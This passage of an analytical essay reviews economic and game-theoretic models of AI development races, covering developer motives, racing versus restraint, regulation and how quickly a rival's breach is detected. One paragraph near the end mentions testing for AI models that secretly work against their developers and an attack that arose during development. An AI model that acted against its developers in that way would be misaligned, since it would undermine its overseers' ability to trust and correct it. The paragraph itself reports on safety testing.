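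The best spending figures are for total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power each large developer uses for research and development and for running its models. These estimates count safety research together with research that makes models more capable, so they cannot show what share goes to safety.

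More precise counts of safety staff and publications would still not show whether a company is motivated by security or profit. They measure only the safety work that a company has labelled or chosen to show, and a company seeking profit would fund that work too, because it may win over customers, recruits and regulators. A rating based on company disclosures would have the same weakness. Spending on safety work that earns no credit would distinguish the two motives better, but companies have little reason to publish it.

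### A formula for security

In an economic model by Catalini and colleagues, two competing economies each want security, defined as their own AI capability minus ψ times their rival's. ψ (psi) is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. Alignment work aims to make AI do what people intend. If it slows the growth of capability, an economy that pauses for it loses security while its rival continues. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that both sides will cut alignment to the minimum.

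They don't work through the case where ψ is 1, in which each side's security is just its lead over the other. A side that is ahead by three units scores 3 and its rival scores −3. The two scores always sum to zero, so no agreement can improve both. When the sides are level, each scores zero whether they both race or both stop.

Other values of ψ don't solve the problem. If ψ is 0.5 and two evenly matched sides have 10 units of capability each, both score 5. If both had stopped at 5 units, they would score only 2.5. Mutual restraint helps them only when ψ is above 1, which means that each side loses more from a unit of its rival's capability than it gains from a unit of its own.

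ψ also does not affect what either side does. One more unit of capability always adds one point to a side's score, whatever its rival has chosen, so each side races even if the other holds back, as a dominance seeker would. The formula cannot represent a party that would gladly stop if its rival did, even though it is named for security.

When ψ is 1, mutual restraint can help only if the formula includes a separate term for a shared disaster. Suppose each side can go slowly and gain one unit of capability, or go fast and gain two. In the right-hand column below, every unit that either side gains also lowers each side's payoff by half a point because of the added danger. The numbers are illustrative.

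| Outcome | Own score, capability only | Own score with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Only this side goes fast | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both go slowly | 0 | −1 |
| Both go fast | 0 | −2 |
| Only the rival goes fast | −1 | −2.5 |

With the danger included, both sides prefer going slowly together (−1) to going fast together (−2), although each still does better by going fast whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an enforced limit would help both. If the danger lowered each side's payoff by more than one point per unit, each would go slowly even if its rival did not. Catalini and colleagues treat more alignment as better for the world than the competitive outcome, but they leave the value of safety out of the function that determines what the two sides do.

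### Gan's model of a race for profit

Profit seekers could produce a dangerous race without any fear or ambition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that care only about what their companies will be worth. They go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets another 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Each developer then tries to maximise

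chance of no disaster × discount for waiting × (company value + prize × chance of winning it).

In Gan's model, three developers compete for commercial leadership, and a disaster at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Going more slowly usually lowers the risk, because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later AI model less dangerous. But a slower developer also spends more months with each dangerous AI model, which adds some risk.

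Gan distinguishes two reasons why developers go faster than is good for them as a group. The first is that they are competing for a prize. If three developers finish together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one finishes a year before the other two, its chance rises to 55 per cent, but the others' chances fall by the same total, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. The second reason is the hazard externality, which means that each developer counts only its own loss from a disaster.

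To compare these forces, Gan asks how much safer a month of delay must make the world before a developer accepts it. This required reduction in hazard (the monthly rate of disaster, added up over the takeoff period) is the developer's "hurdle". Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to a developer because its income arrives sooner, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of the prize improve. Since it bears only a third of the danger it adds, it demands three times the total of 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before it will wait. In general the hurdle is

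Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) the sensitivity of the contest to a month's head start, and π (pi) the prize's share of the industry's final value. A common rule gives every developer the same research share, so they all finish together and nobody's odds change. The industry then counts the whole hazard and its hurdle is only r.

| What drives the developers | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of disaster |
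|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the research share of 0.06 per cent is nearly a halt. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would lengthen the period to 30 months and lower the chance of disaster to 47 per cent.

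The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

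All these figures assume a 75 per cent chance of disaster at full speed, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average is 44 per cent, less than half, so the hazard externality matters more than the prize in this case.

### An assumed speed

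Gan's conclusion about the contest depends heavily on an assumption about how fast the developers race. Gan set the research share at 50 per cent and then chose the contest sensitivity, κ, that makes profit-seeking developers pick that share. At that share, another month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 per cent. Impatience and the hazard externality can explain why developers refuse a month's delay that would lower it by up to 0.75 per cent. The contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points, because nothing else in the model can.

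Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the contest's part of the hurdle, so the finding that the prize drives the race nearly restates the assumption that developers race this fast. The fit does not show that the missing 7.5 per cent comes from profit. A developer seeking dominance for its own sake would also refuse to wait, as would one seeking security because it feared what a careless rival might do with a lead. Under Gan's method, either motive would appear as the pull of a commercial prize.

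In the model, the contest's share of the gap is fairly stable. If Gan assumes a racing share of 25 or 75 per cent and refits the contest, ending the contest first still closes 90 or 92 per cent of the gap. But if the contest were half as sensitive to a head start and were not refitted, research would fall to 8 per cent and the chance of disaster to 49 per cent. The race Gan describes thus depends on a market that rewards early arrival quite strongly.

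No contest can produce the assumed speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. In the second case, impatience and the hazard externality would already push developers past a 50 per cent share. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which Gan reasonably expects to be more dangerous, but they show how much the result depends on a high estimate of the risk.

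The model also leaves out most of the commercial reasons for safety. It excludes lawsuits and income from customers, and it fixes the share of computing power used for safety. Only the prospect of a disaster that ends their business restrains these developers. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they cannot react to one another during the race.

### Three ways to slow the race

Gan uses the model to compare a common rule with restraint by one developer alone. If one developer adopts the research share of 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of disaster then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary promise by all three to adopt the low share would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

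A little restraint by one developer may not change its rivals' pace. When three developers are roughly level, a rival slows in response only if the prize is worth more than three times the company's other value. If the prize is worth less than that, the rival speeds up. Gan's main case is exactly at this threshold. A profit seeker may therefore respond to a rival's slowdown much as either a security seeker or a dominance seeker would, depending on the size of a prize that nobody outside the company can measure.

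In the model, open source surprisingly slows research. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models and add to the danger everywhere, so its effect on the shared danger would be proportional to its effect on everyone's arrival date. Each developer would then weigh danger against arrival date as the industry does, and research would fall to the level of the common rule. Developers would slow down because they gain so little from discoveries they must give away immediately.

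Gan lists ways in which real publication falls short of this. A developer that delays release regains a head start until it publishes. Developers may also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Gan leaves these foreign rivals out of the model, although an American rule on publication could not bind them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised in September 2026 to accept safety controls and audits, does not slow the race in Gan's model. It sets no limit on speed, so developers still gain as much from going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But developers would also devote all the rest, 75 per cent, to research,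 because safer AI models make speed less dangerous. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would cut the chance of disaster to about 4 per cent.

This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan models the accord, which might change safety work but lets each developer choose its own speed. In practice, however, an auditor whose objections could delay a training run would limit speed. Gan also says the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

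### Racing at a loss and asking for rules

In Gan's main case, the race gets worse as more developers join. Two developers would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research, three would devote 50 per cent, and four would devote 95 per cent, the maximum allowed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

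When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An invented example shows how a firm can rationally join a race in which it expects a loss. Suppose the other firms' racing creates a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 100, including one that stayed out. Staying out then has an expected value of −30. Joining raises the chance of disaster to 32 per cent but brings an expected prize of 5, for an expected value of −27. The firm therefore joins, although it would have lost nothing if nobody raced.

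Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so limits on computing power could make disaster more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer course, because its rivals should then slow down too. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which how rivals respond to a little restraint depends on the size of the prize.

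Firms in such a race have a selfish reason to want regulation. A rule that slows everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may ask for common rules for this reason, and not only out of concern for the public. An executive who warns of disaster, invests billions in the technology and asks the government to regulate it may be behaving consistently, even if the company cares only about money.

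A call for rules therefore does not show which motive a developer has. A security seeker wants rules that give it time for testing. A profit seeker wants relief from an expensive race, or rules that newcomers will struggle to afford. Even a dominance seeker may accept a limit if someone enforces it on its rivals too, and it has good reason to support a limit it expects to evade. Microsoft, for example, could have asked for rules on facial recognition because it worried about political freedom or because it didn't want to pay for safeguards its competitors could skip.

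The details of a developer's regulatory proposal reveal somewhat more about its motives. A developer that asks for inspections of its own unreleased models, or for a limit that would bind it before its rivals, is less likely to be seeking dominance. Security and profit motives remain hard to tell apart, because a profit seeker can accept strict rules if its competitors must follow them too. How a developer behaves without rules is better evidence. A profit seeker that has asked for regulation and failed to get it has no reason to keep funding safety work that neither protects its business nor improves its reputation.

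## When mutual restraint is stable

Without a regulator to enforce a limit, restraint lasts only if each developer does better by keeping to the limit than by breaking it. In game theory, a set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium depends on what the developers stand to gain or lose and on what they believe about each other.

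### How sure a developer must be

With the payoffs used earlier, a security seeker values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. If it believes its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be above 2/3.

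A company that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. The threshold is this high because, compared with matching its rival, a company loses two points if it holds back while the rival races, but only one if it races while the rival holds back.

Doubts about the rival's motives make restraint harder. A dominance seeker always races, so the chance that a rival holds back is the chance that it is a security seeker multiplied by the chance that a security seeker holds back. If a company is 80 per cent sure that its rival is a security seeker, restraint is worthwhile only if security seekers hold back at least 83 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.83 is about 2/3. Security seekers may hold back that often if they expect each other to, but they may also all race. If the company is only 60 per cent sure, restraint isn't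 worthwhile even if every security seeker holds back. Two security seekers this unsure of each other will race, although both would have received 4 if they had known each other's motives.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) shows, for a general version of this game, that one party's mistrust can be enough to cause a race. Suppose one company is 60 per cent sure it can trust its rival, while the rival is 95 per cent sure it can trust the company. The company races because of its doubts, and the rival races too because it knows about them. To avoid a race, a developer therefore has to win its rivals' trust as well as trust them.

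These calculations allow for only two kinds of developer, but real developers differ by degrees. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that in that case even a tiny chance of meeting a dominance seeker can make a race certain. Suppose 2 per cent of developers would race whatever happened, and another 3 per cent are so nervous that a 2 per cent chance of facing a racer makes them race as well. The chance of facing a racer is now 5 per cent, which is enough to make still more developers race, and so on. The process stops only if too few of the remaining developers are nervous enough to react.

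Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can stop this process, even when it binds nobody. In their model, each side sends a peaceful or an aggressive message before it chooses. A peaceful message is informative only if some players don't send it. Players who mainly want to match the other side send the aggressive message because they then know what the other side will do, even though that side becomes more likely to arm. This makes a peaceful message from anyone else easier to believe. If dominance seekers are rare enough, talk cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side arms whatever it hears. The public exchange between Amodei and Altman in September 2026 could therefore have had some effect without binding either company, but only if each thought the other unlikely to be a dominance seeker.

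Some advocates of racing think the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than it seems to, and makes the other side more likely to race. If these points make racing against a restrained rival less valuable than mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt and trust starts to matter.

### Five conditions for cooperation

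Askell and colleagues write the same calculation in a general form. A company expects a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Cooperation is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each letter corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation more likely. The table below applies these conditions to the security seeker's payoffs, starting from the 67 per cent threshold.

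| Condition | What it means | Threshold after a one-point improvement | After a two-point improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (p) | The company is more confident that others will cooperate | Stays at 67%, but is easier to reach | Stays at 67%, but is easier to reach |
| Shared upside (a) | Mutual restraint is worth more | 50% | 40% |
| Low exposure (b) | Holding back alone costs less | 50% | Any chance at all |
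| Low advantage (c) | Racing against a restrained rival gains less | 50% | 40% |
| Shared downside (d) | Mutual racing is worse | 50% | Any chance at all |

Small improvements in any of the four payoffs help equally here, but large ones don't. Making mutual restraint more rewarding reduces the need for trust but never removes it. If holding back alone is no worse than mutual racing, however, a security seeker has nothing to lose by trying restraint. This supports Jervis's emphasis on the fear of holding back alone. Making mutual racing worse has the same effect on the threshold, but if that means making disaster more likely, developers would be better off reducing exposure.

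Trust alone does not lead a dominance seeker to restrain itself. Its payoff from mutual restraint would first have to rise by more than one point, or its payoff from racing against a restrained rival would have to fall by more than one. If the payoff from mutual restraint rose from 3 to 5, the dominance seeker would be in a stag hunt, with the same threshold of two-thirds. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They also note that trust can reduce restraint in games such as Chicken, where a player that expects the other side to give way has less reason to give way itself.

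Other industries have found ways to meet these conditions. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They also compare two self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

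Askell and colleagues point out that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company may cut safety without meaning to break an agreement. Two companies may also disagree about whether one of them has kept the agreement.

### A race with a finishing line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early model of an AI race, treats safety as a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

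A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to cut safety. If enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity could come from fear of a careless rival, lost profit or a wish to be first, so the model doesn't depend on a particular motive.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected value would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses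 a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With enmity of 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.6.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning it gets from cutting precautions against the added danger if it wins. The two balance at a safety level s of μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ, because cutting precautions makes less difference to who wins when μ is larger.

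The following chances of disaster come from putting μ = 2 into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of safety. When teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a large lead can be careful, but a leader with a close rival has to take large risks. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as either alternative. If μ and enmity are both low, teams are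 safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

People also seem to respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. Companies may behave differently from individuals in an experiment, but the result suggests that news of a rival's progress can itself reduce safety.

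Armstrong and colleagues' result concerns knowledge of capability in a race where each team chooses its level of safety once. No team can see what the others chose and respond, so information cannot help anyone enforce restraint. The result therefore doesn't mean that developers should hide everything from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

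Competing teams could gain from an enforceable agreement. If two teams with enmity of 1 know nothing about capabilities and μ is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a value of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could then gain by cutting its precautions a little.

Sharing the prize can also make teams safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms think giving the money to those causes is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then works like an enmity of 0.625, because firms have less to lose by coming second. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from the promise when the race is most dangerous.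 To stop some firms from leaving the sacrifice to others, they propose that the promise take effect only if every firm signs. The promise still depends on a very powerful winner keeping it.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Restraint has better prospects if developers can change speed when a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Above it, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

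Until then, each additional unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profits by α (alpha), and each additional unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β (beta), where α is larger than β. Development has no other cost, and the firms care only about profit.

If two equally capable firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which here means developing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing therefore slows each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). They prefer to pace together only if the danger of racing outweighs this loss.

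The hazard may rise throughout a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing hazard. They compare it with two cutoffs. The lower, (1 − g)(α − β), is the growth that firms lose by pacing together. The upper, (1 − g)α, is the growth that a firm loses by pacing while its rival races. The second loss is larger because the rival's capability keeps growing at full speed.

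In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

In this example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate, which measures how much less the firms value later profits, is 3. For each unit of current profit, firms that start level on the threshold get 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 from pacing together and 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345 from racing. Both would rather pace, but either would race if it expected its rival to race regardless.

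Now suppose that one firm has a small lead. Its capability is 0.20, which is at the threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader alone slows to the pace of safety, it gains a short period of safety, but the rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader receives 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

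If the rival joins in pacing once it has caught up, the leader gets about 0.370 by the same calculation. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join in. This threshold is far below the two-thirds in the simple game, although the payoffs are not directly comparable. The leader can accept these odds because it can speed up again as soon as the rival draws level and keeps going, so it risks only a small lead.

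The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so its numbers are hard to interpret. If the discount rate of 3 represents 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years. The effective hazard of 0.9 is then 3 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year.

### The threat of renewed racing

Two firms can sustain the slower pace if each keeps to it as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks away. A firm that breaks away starts a race worth 0.345 to it, while keeping to the slower pace is worth 0.40. Neither firm can therefore gain by breaking away, as long as the other would see it immediately.

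The threat to race works only if a firm would want to carry it out. In the middle range it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Below the lower cutoff, the threat deters neither firm, since both would rather race together than pace. Above the upper cutoff, a leader doesn't need the threat as a reason to slow down. Its own capability sets the level of danger, so it can gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

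Punishing a breach with an endless race would be dangerous in practice, because one false alarm could start it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues mention the value of some forgiveness in repeated games. Cheating is also more attractive when there is a delay before it is discovered. Fudenberg and Koh address this problem in an extension of this model and in their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin*.

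Firms that want only profit can therefore restrain each other, as long as a disaster would end their profits too. They don't have to fear each other's intentions or care about the public. In the middle range, they would accept mutual restraint on the same terms as security seekers.

Restraint can also be stable between fierce rivals. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, each firm would lose nearly as much from its rival's progress as it gained from its own. They would then gain very little if both raced, and the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so even a small danger could make pacing stable. But the upper cutoff would stay at 1.0, so firms that expected each other to race could remain stuck in a race across a wider range of danger levels.

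Profit-seeking firms may also settle on an arrangement that is stable but unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough and the hazard is neither too low nor too high, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. This suits the firms because they count only their own losses from a disaster.

### How far the result carries over

The lower cutoff is hard to meet in a fast-growing industry. If racing would increase both firms' profits by 40 per cent a year and pacing by 20 per cent, the effective hazard would have to be at least 20 per cent a year before they preferred to pace. A danger of 5 per cent a year would alarm almost anyone else but would not restrain them. But the model may overstate the reward for racing, because it assumes that extra capability keeps raising profits at the same rate forever. If the market would eventually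 stop growing, a smaller danger might be enough to make the firms pace.

Firms also have to start slowing down early enough. A pause doesn't remove the danger from models already above the threshold, so the firms remain at risk until safety catches up, and if safety is too far behind, they prefer to keep racing. In a version of the example where models above the threshold carry a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or a little under four years at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Developers that agree in principle to slow down may therefore no longer want to after a few more years of racing.

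With more rivals, a developer needs more confidence in each of them. Suppose that one racing rival is enough to make restraint worthless to the security seeker with a threshold of two-thirds. If rivals decide independently, it must be 82 per cent sure that each of two rivals will show restraint, or 90 per cent sure of each of four. In Gan's model of three developers, restraint by one achieves much less than a common rule, but the model does not allow for the threat that sustains restraint between Fudenberg and Koh's two firms. A larger group could use the same threat, though a small developer might break away if the others would not start a dangerous race in response.

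A stronger assumption is that the risk is known. Fudenberg and Koh's firms agree on the hazard, while real developers disagree about it. Suppose one firm thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3. The second firm expects 0.43 from racing together and 0.40 from pacing, so it will race even if it is certain that the first would hold back. It looks like a dominance seeker to its rival, although both firms want the same thing and differ only about the facts. Better evidence about the danger could change its behaviour, but not reassurance about the rival's intentions.

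The model also assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms, although developers do much of the research themselves. Faster progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be high enough to rule out constant racing. But faster progress requires more computing power. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so four times as much computing power for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A firm that paid for this would also raise its rival's threshold. Two profit-seeking firms might therefore keep to a common pace, but each might leave the other to do the research that determines that pace.

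The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits matters most for profit seekers. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 but only half of all disasters would put the firms out of business, they treat the hazard as 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, so they race. Disasters that kill many people but leave the industry intact would do little to restrain such firms.

Bova and colleagues point out that an accident followed by a complete ban on the technology could have the same effect as a disaster that destroys the world, as long as every firm is hit equally. A government could therefore make restraint more stable by convincing developers that a serious accident would close the whole industry. The firms would then have more to lose from racing, even though the technology was no more dangerous.

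Finally, the threat of renewed racing works only if there is time to carry it out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race never ends, and a firm that falls behind still earns something. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI could permanently shut out its rivals, a rival that discovered the breach too late could not punish it. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress makes a repeated game more like a single choice. This also helps explain why greater danger favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in the winner-takes-all race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

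## Seeing and trusting a rival's restraint

The threat of renewed racing deters a company from breaking its promise only if the other company would find out. A developer deciding whether to hold back wants to know what its rival has built, whether the rival is keeping its promise, and what the rival wants.

Evidence about a rival's capability, conduct or motives can leave the other two uncertain. A company that learns exactly how capable its rival's best internal model is still doesn't know how fast the rival is moving now, because the model could come from a sprint that ended last month or one that is still going on. If an inspector confirms that the rival has kept to an agreed pace for a year, the rival's motives remain unclear. A security seeker would have kept to the pace, but so would a profit seeker that found it profitable or a dominance seeker waiting for a better moment to break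 away. Knowing the rival's motives doesn't show how it is behaving either, since a security seeker may race in secret if it fears the other company.

The answers also go out of date at different rates. A model rarely becomes less capable, so an old measurement of its capability still sets a minimum. Conduct can change in a day, and motives can change with a new chief executive or new investors.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

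In Armstrong and colleagues' race, where developers can't respond to each other, knowing a rival's capability can make things worse. Developers that can respond need to learn of a breach soon, and an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how soon. Each company develops models internally and deploys them after a fixed lag, L. A model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed. Both companies start by pacing along the safety threshold, under the same threat that a breach will lead to endless racing.

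A company that breaks the agreement develops at full speed, 1, while its rival continues at the safe speed, g. The rival starts to race when it sees the first of the faster models, after a lag L, and by then the cheater is ahead by (1 − g)L. If the safe speed is half of full speed and the lag is a year, this lead equals six months of full-speed work. Both companies now develop equally fast, so the rival never closes the gap. The cheater earns more until a disaster ends both businesses, and a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

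Whether the lead is worth the danger depends on where the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs described earlier. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, any lag will do, because running ahead isn't worth the danger even if the rival never responds. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a threshold, L*. (This also requires that the hazard stay below the upper cutoff however far the race goes.)

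The table below applies the formula to the fast-growing industry described earlier, in which profits grow by 40 per cent a year if both companies race and by 20 per cent if both pace. Developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 80 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 40 per cent. The hazard is constant above the safety threshold. The discount rate is 50 per cent a year, because the model works here only if the rate is above 40 per cent.

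| Hazard of racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | None |
| 22% | 4 months |
| 25% | 11 months |
| 30% | 2 years |
| 35% | 3.9 years |
| 40% or more | Any |

The lag matters most where the danger only just justifies pacing, and it matters more in a fast industry. In the slower two-firm example given earlier, where one unit of time is about 30 years, a constant hazard of 0.9 gives a limit of about 18 years. A short lag makes pacing possible but not certain, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

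Hidden internal models lengthen the lag. A developer can study a rival's released model by using it, but a company may work with an internal model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outside testers have also had limited access. Until recently they often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company that delays a finished model's release for more safety work may also lengthen the lag, since its rivals then wait longer to learn what it has.

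The Hugging Face attack shows that hidden models can do harm before release, a possibility the extension leaves out. If an internal model can cause a disaster, a secret sprint is more dangerous for the company that attempts it and so less attractive. But the rival also faces a danger that it cannot see and so cannot respond to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators track it.

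### When each waits for the other to stop

Companies can also stop altogether instead of slowing down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes them both, models two companies that advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. In the model, danger comes from advancing the technology and depends only on the more advanced company. The danger ends once both have stopped, but the companies keep earning money from what they have built.

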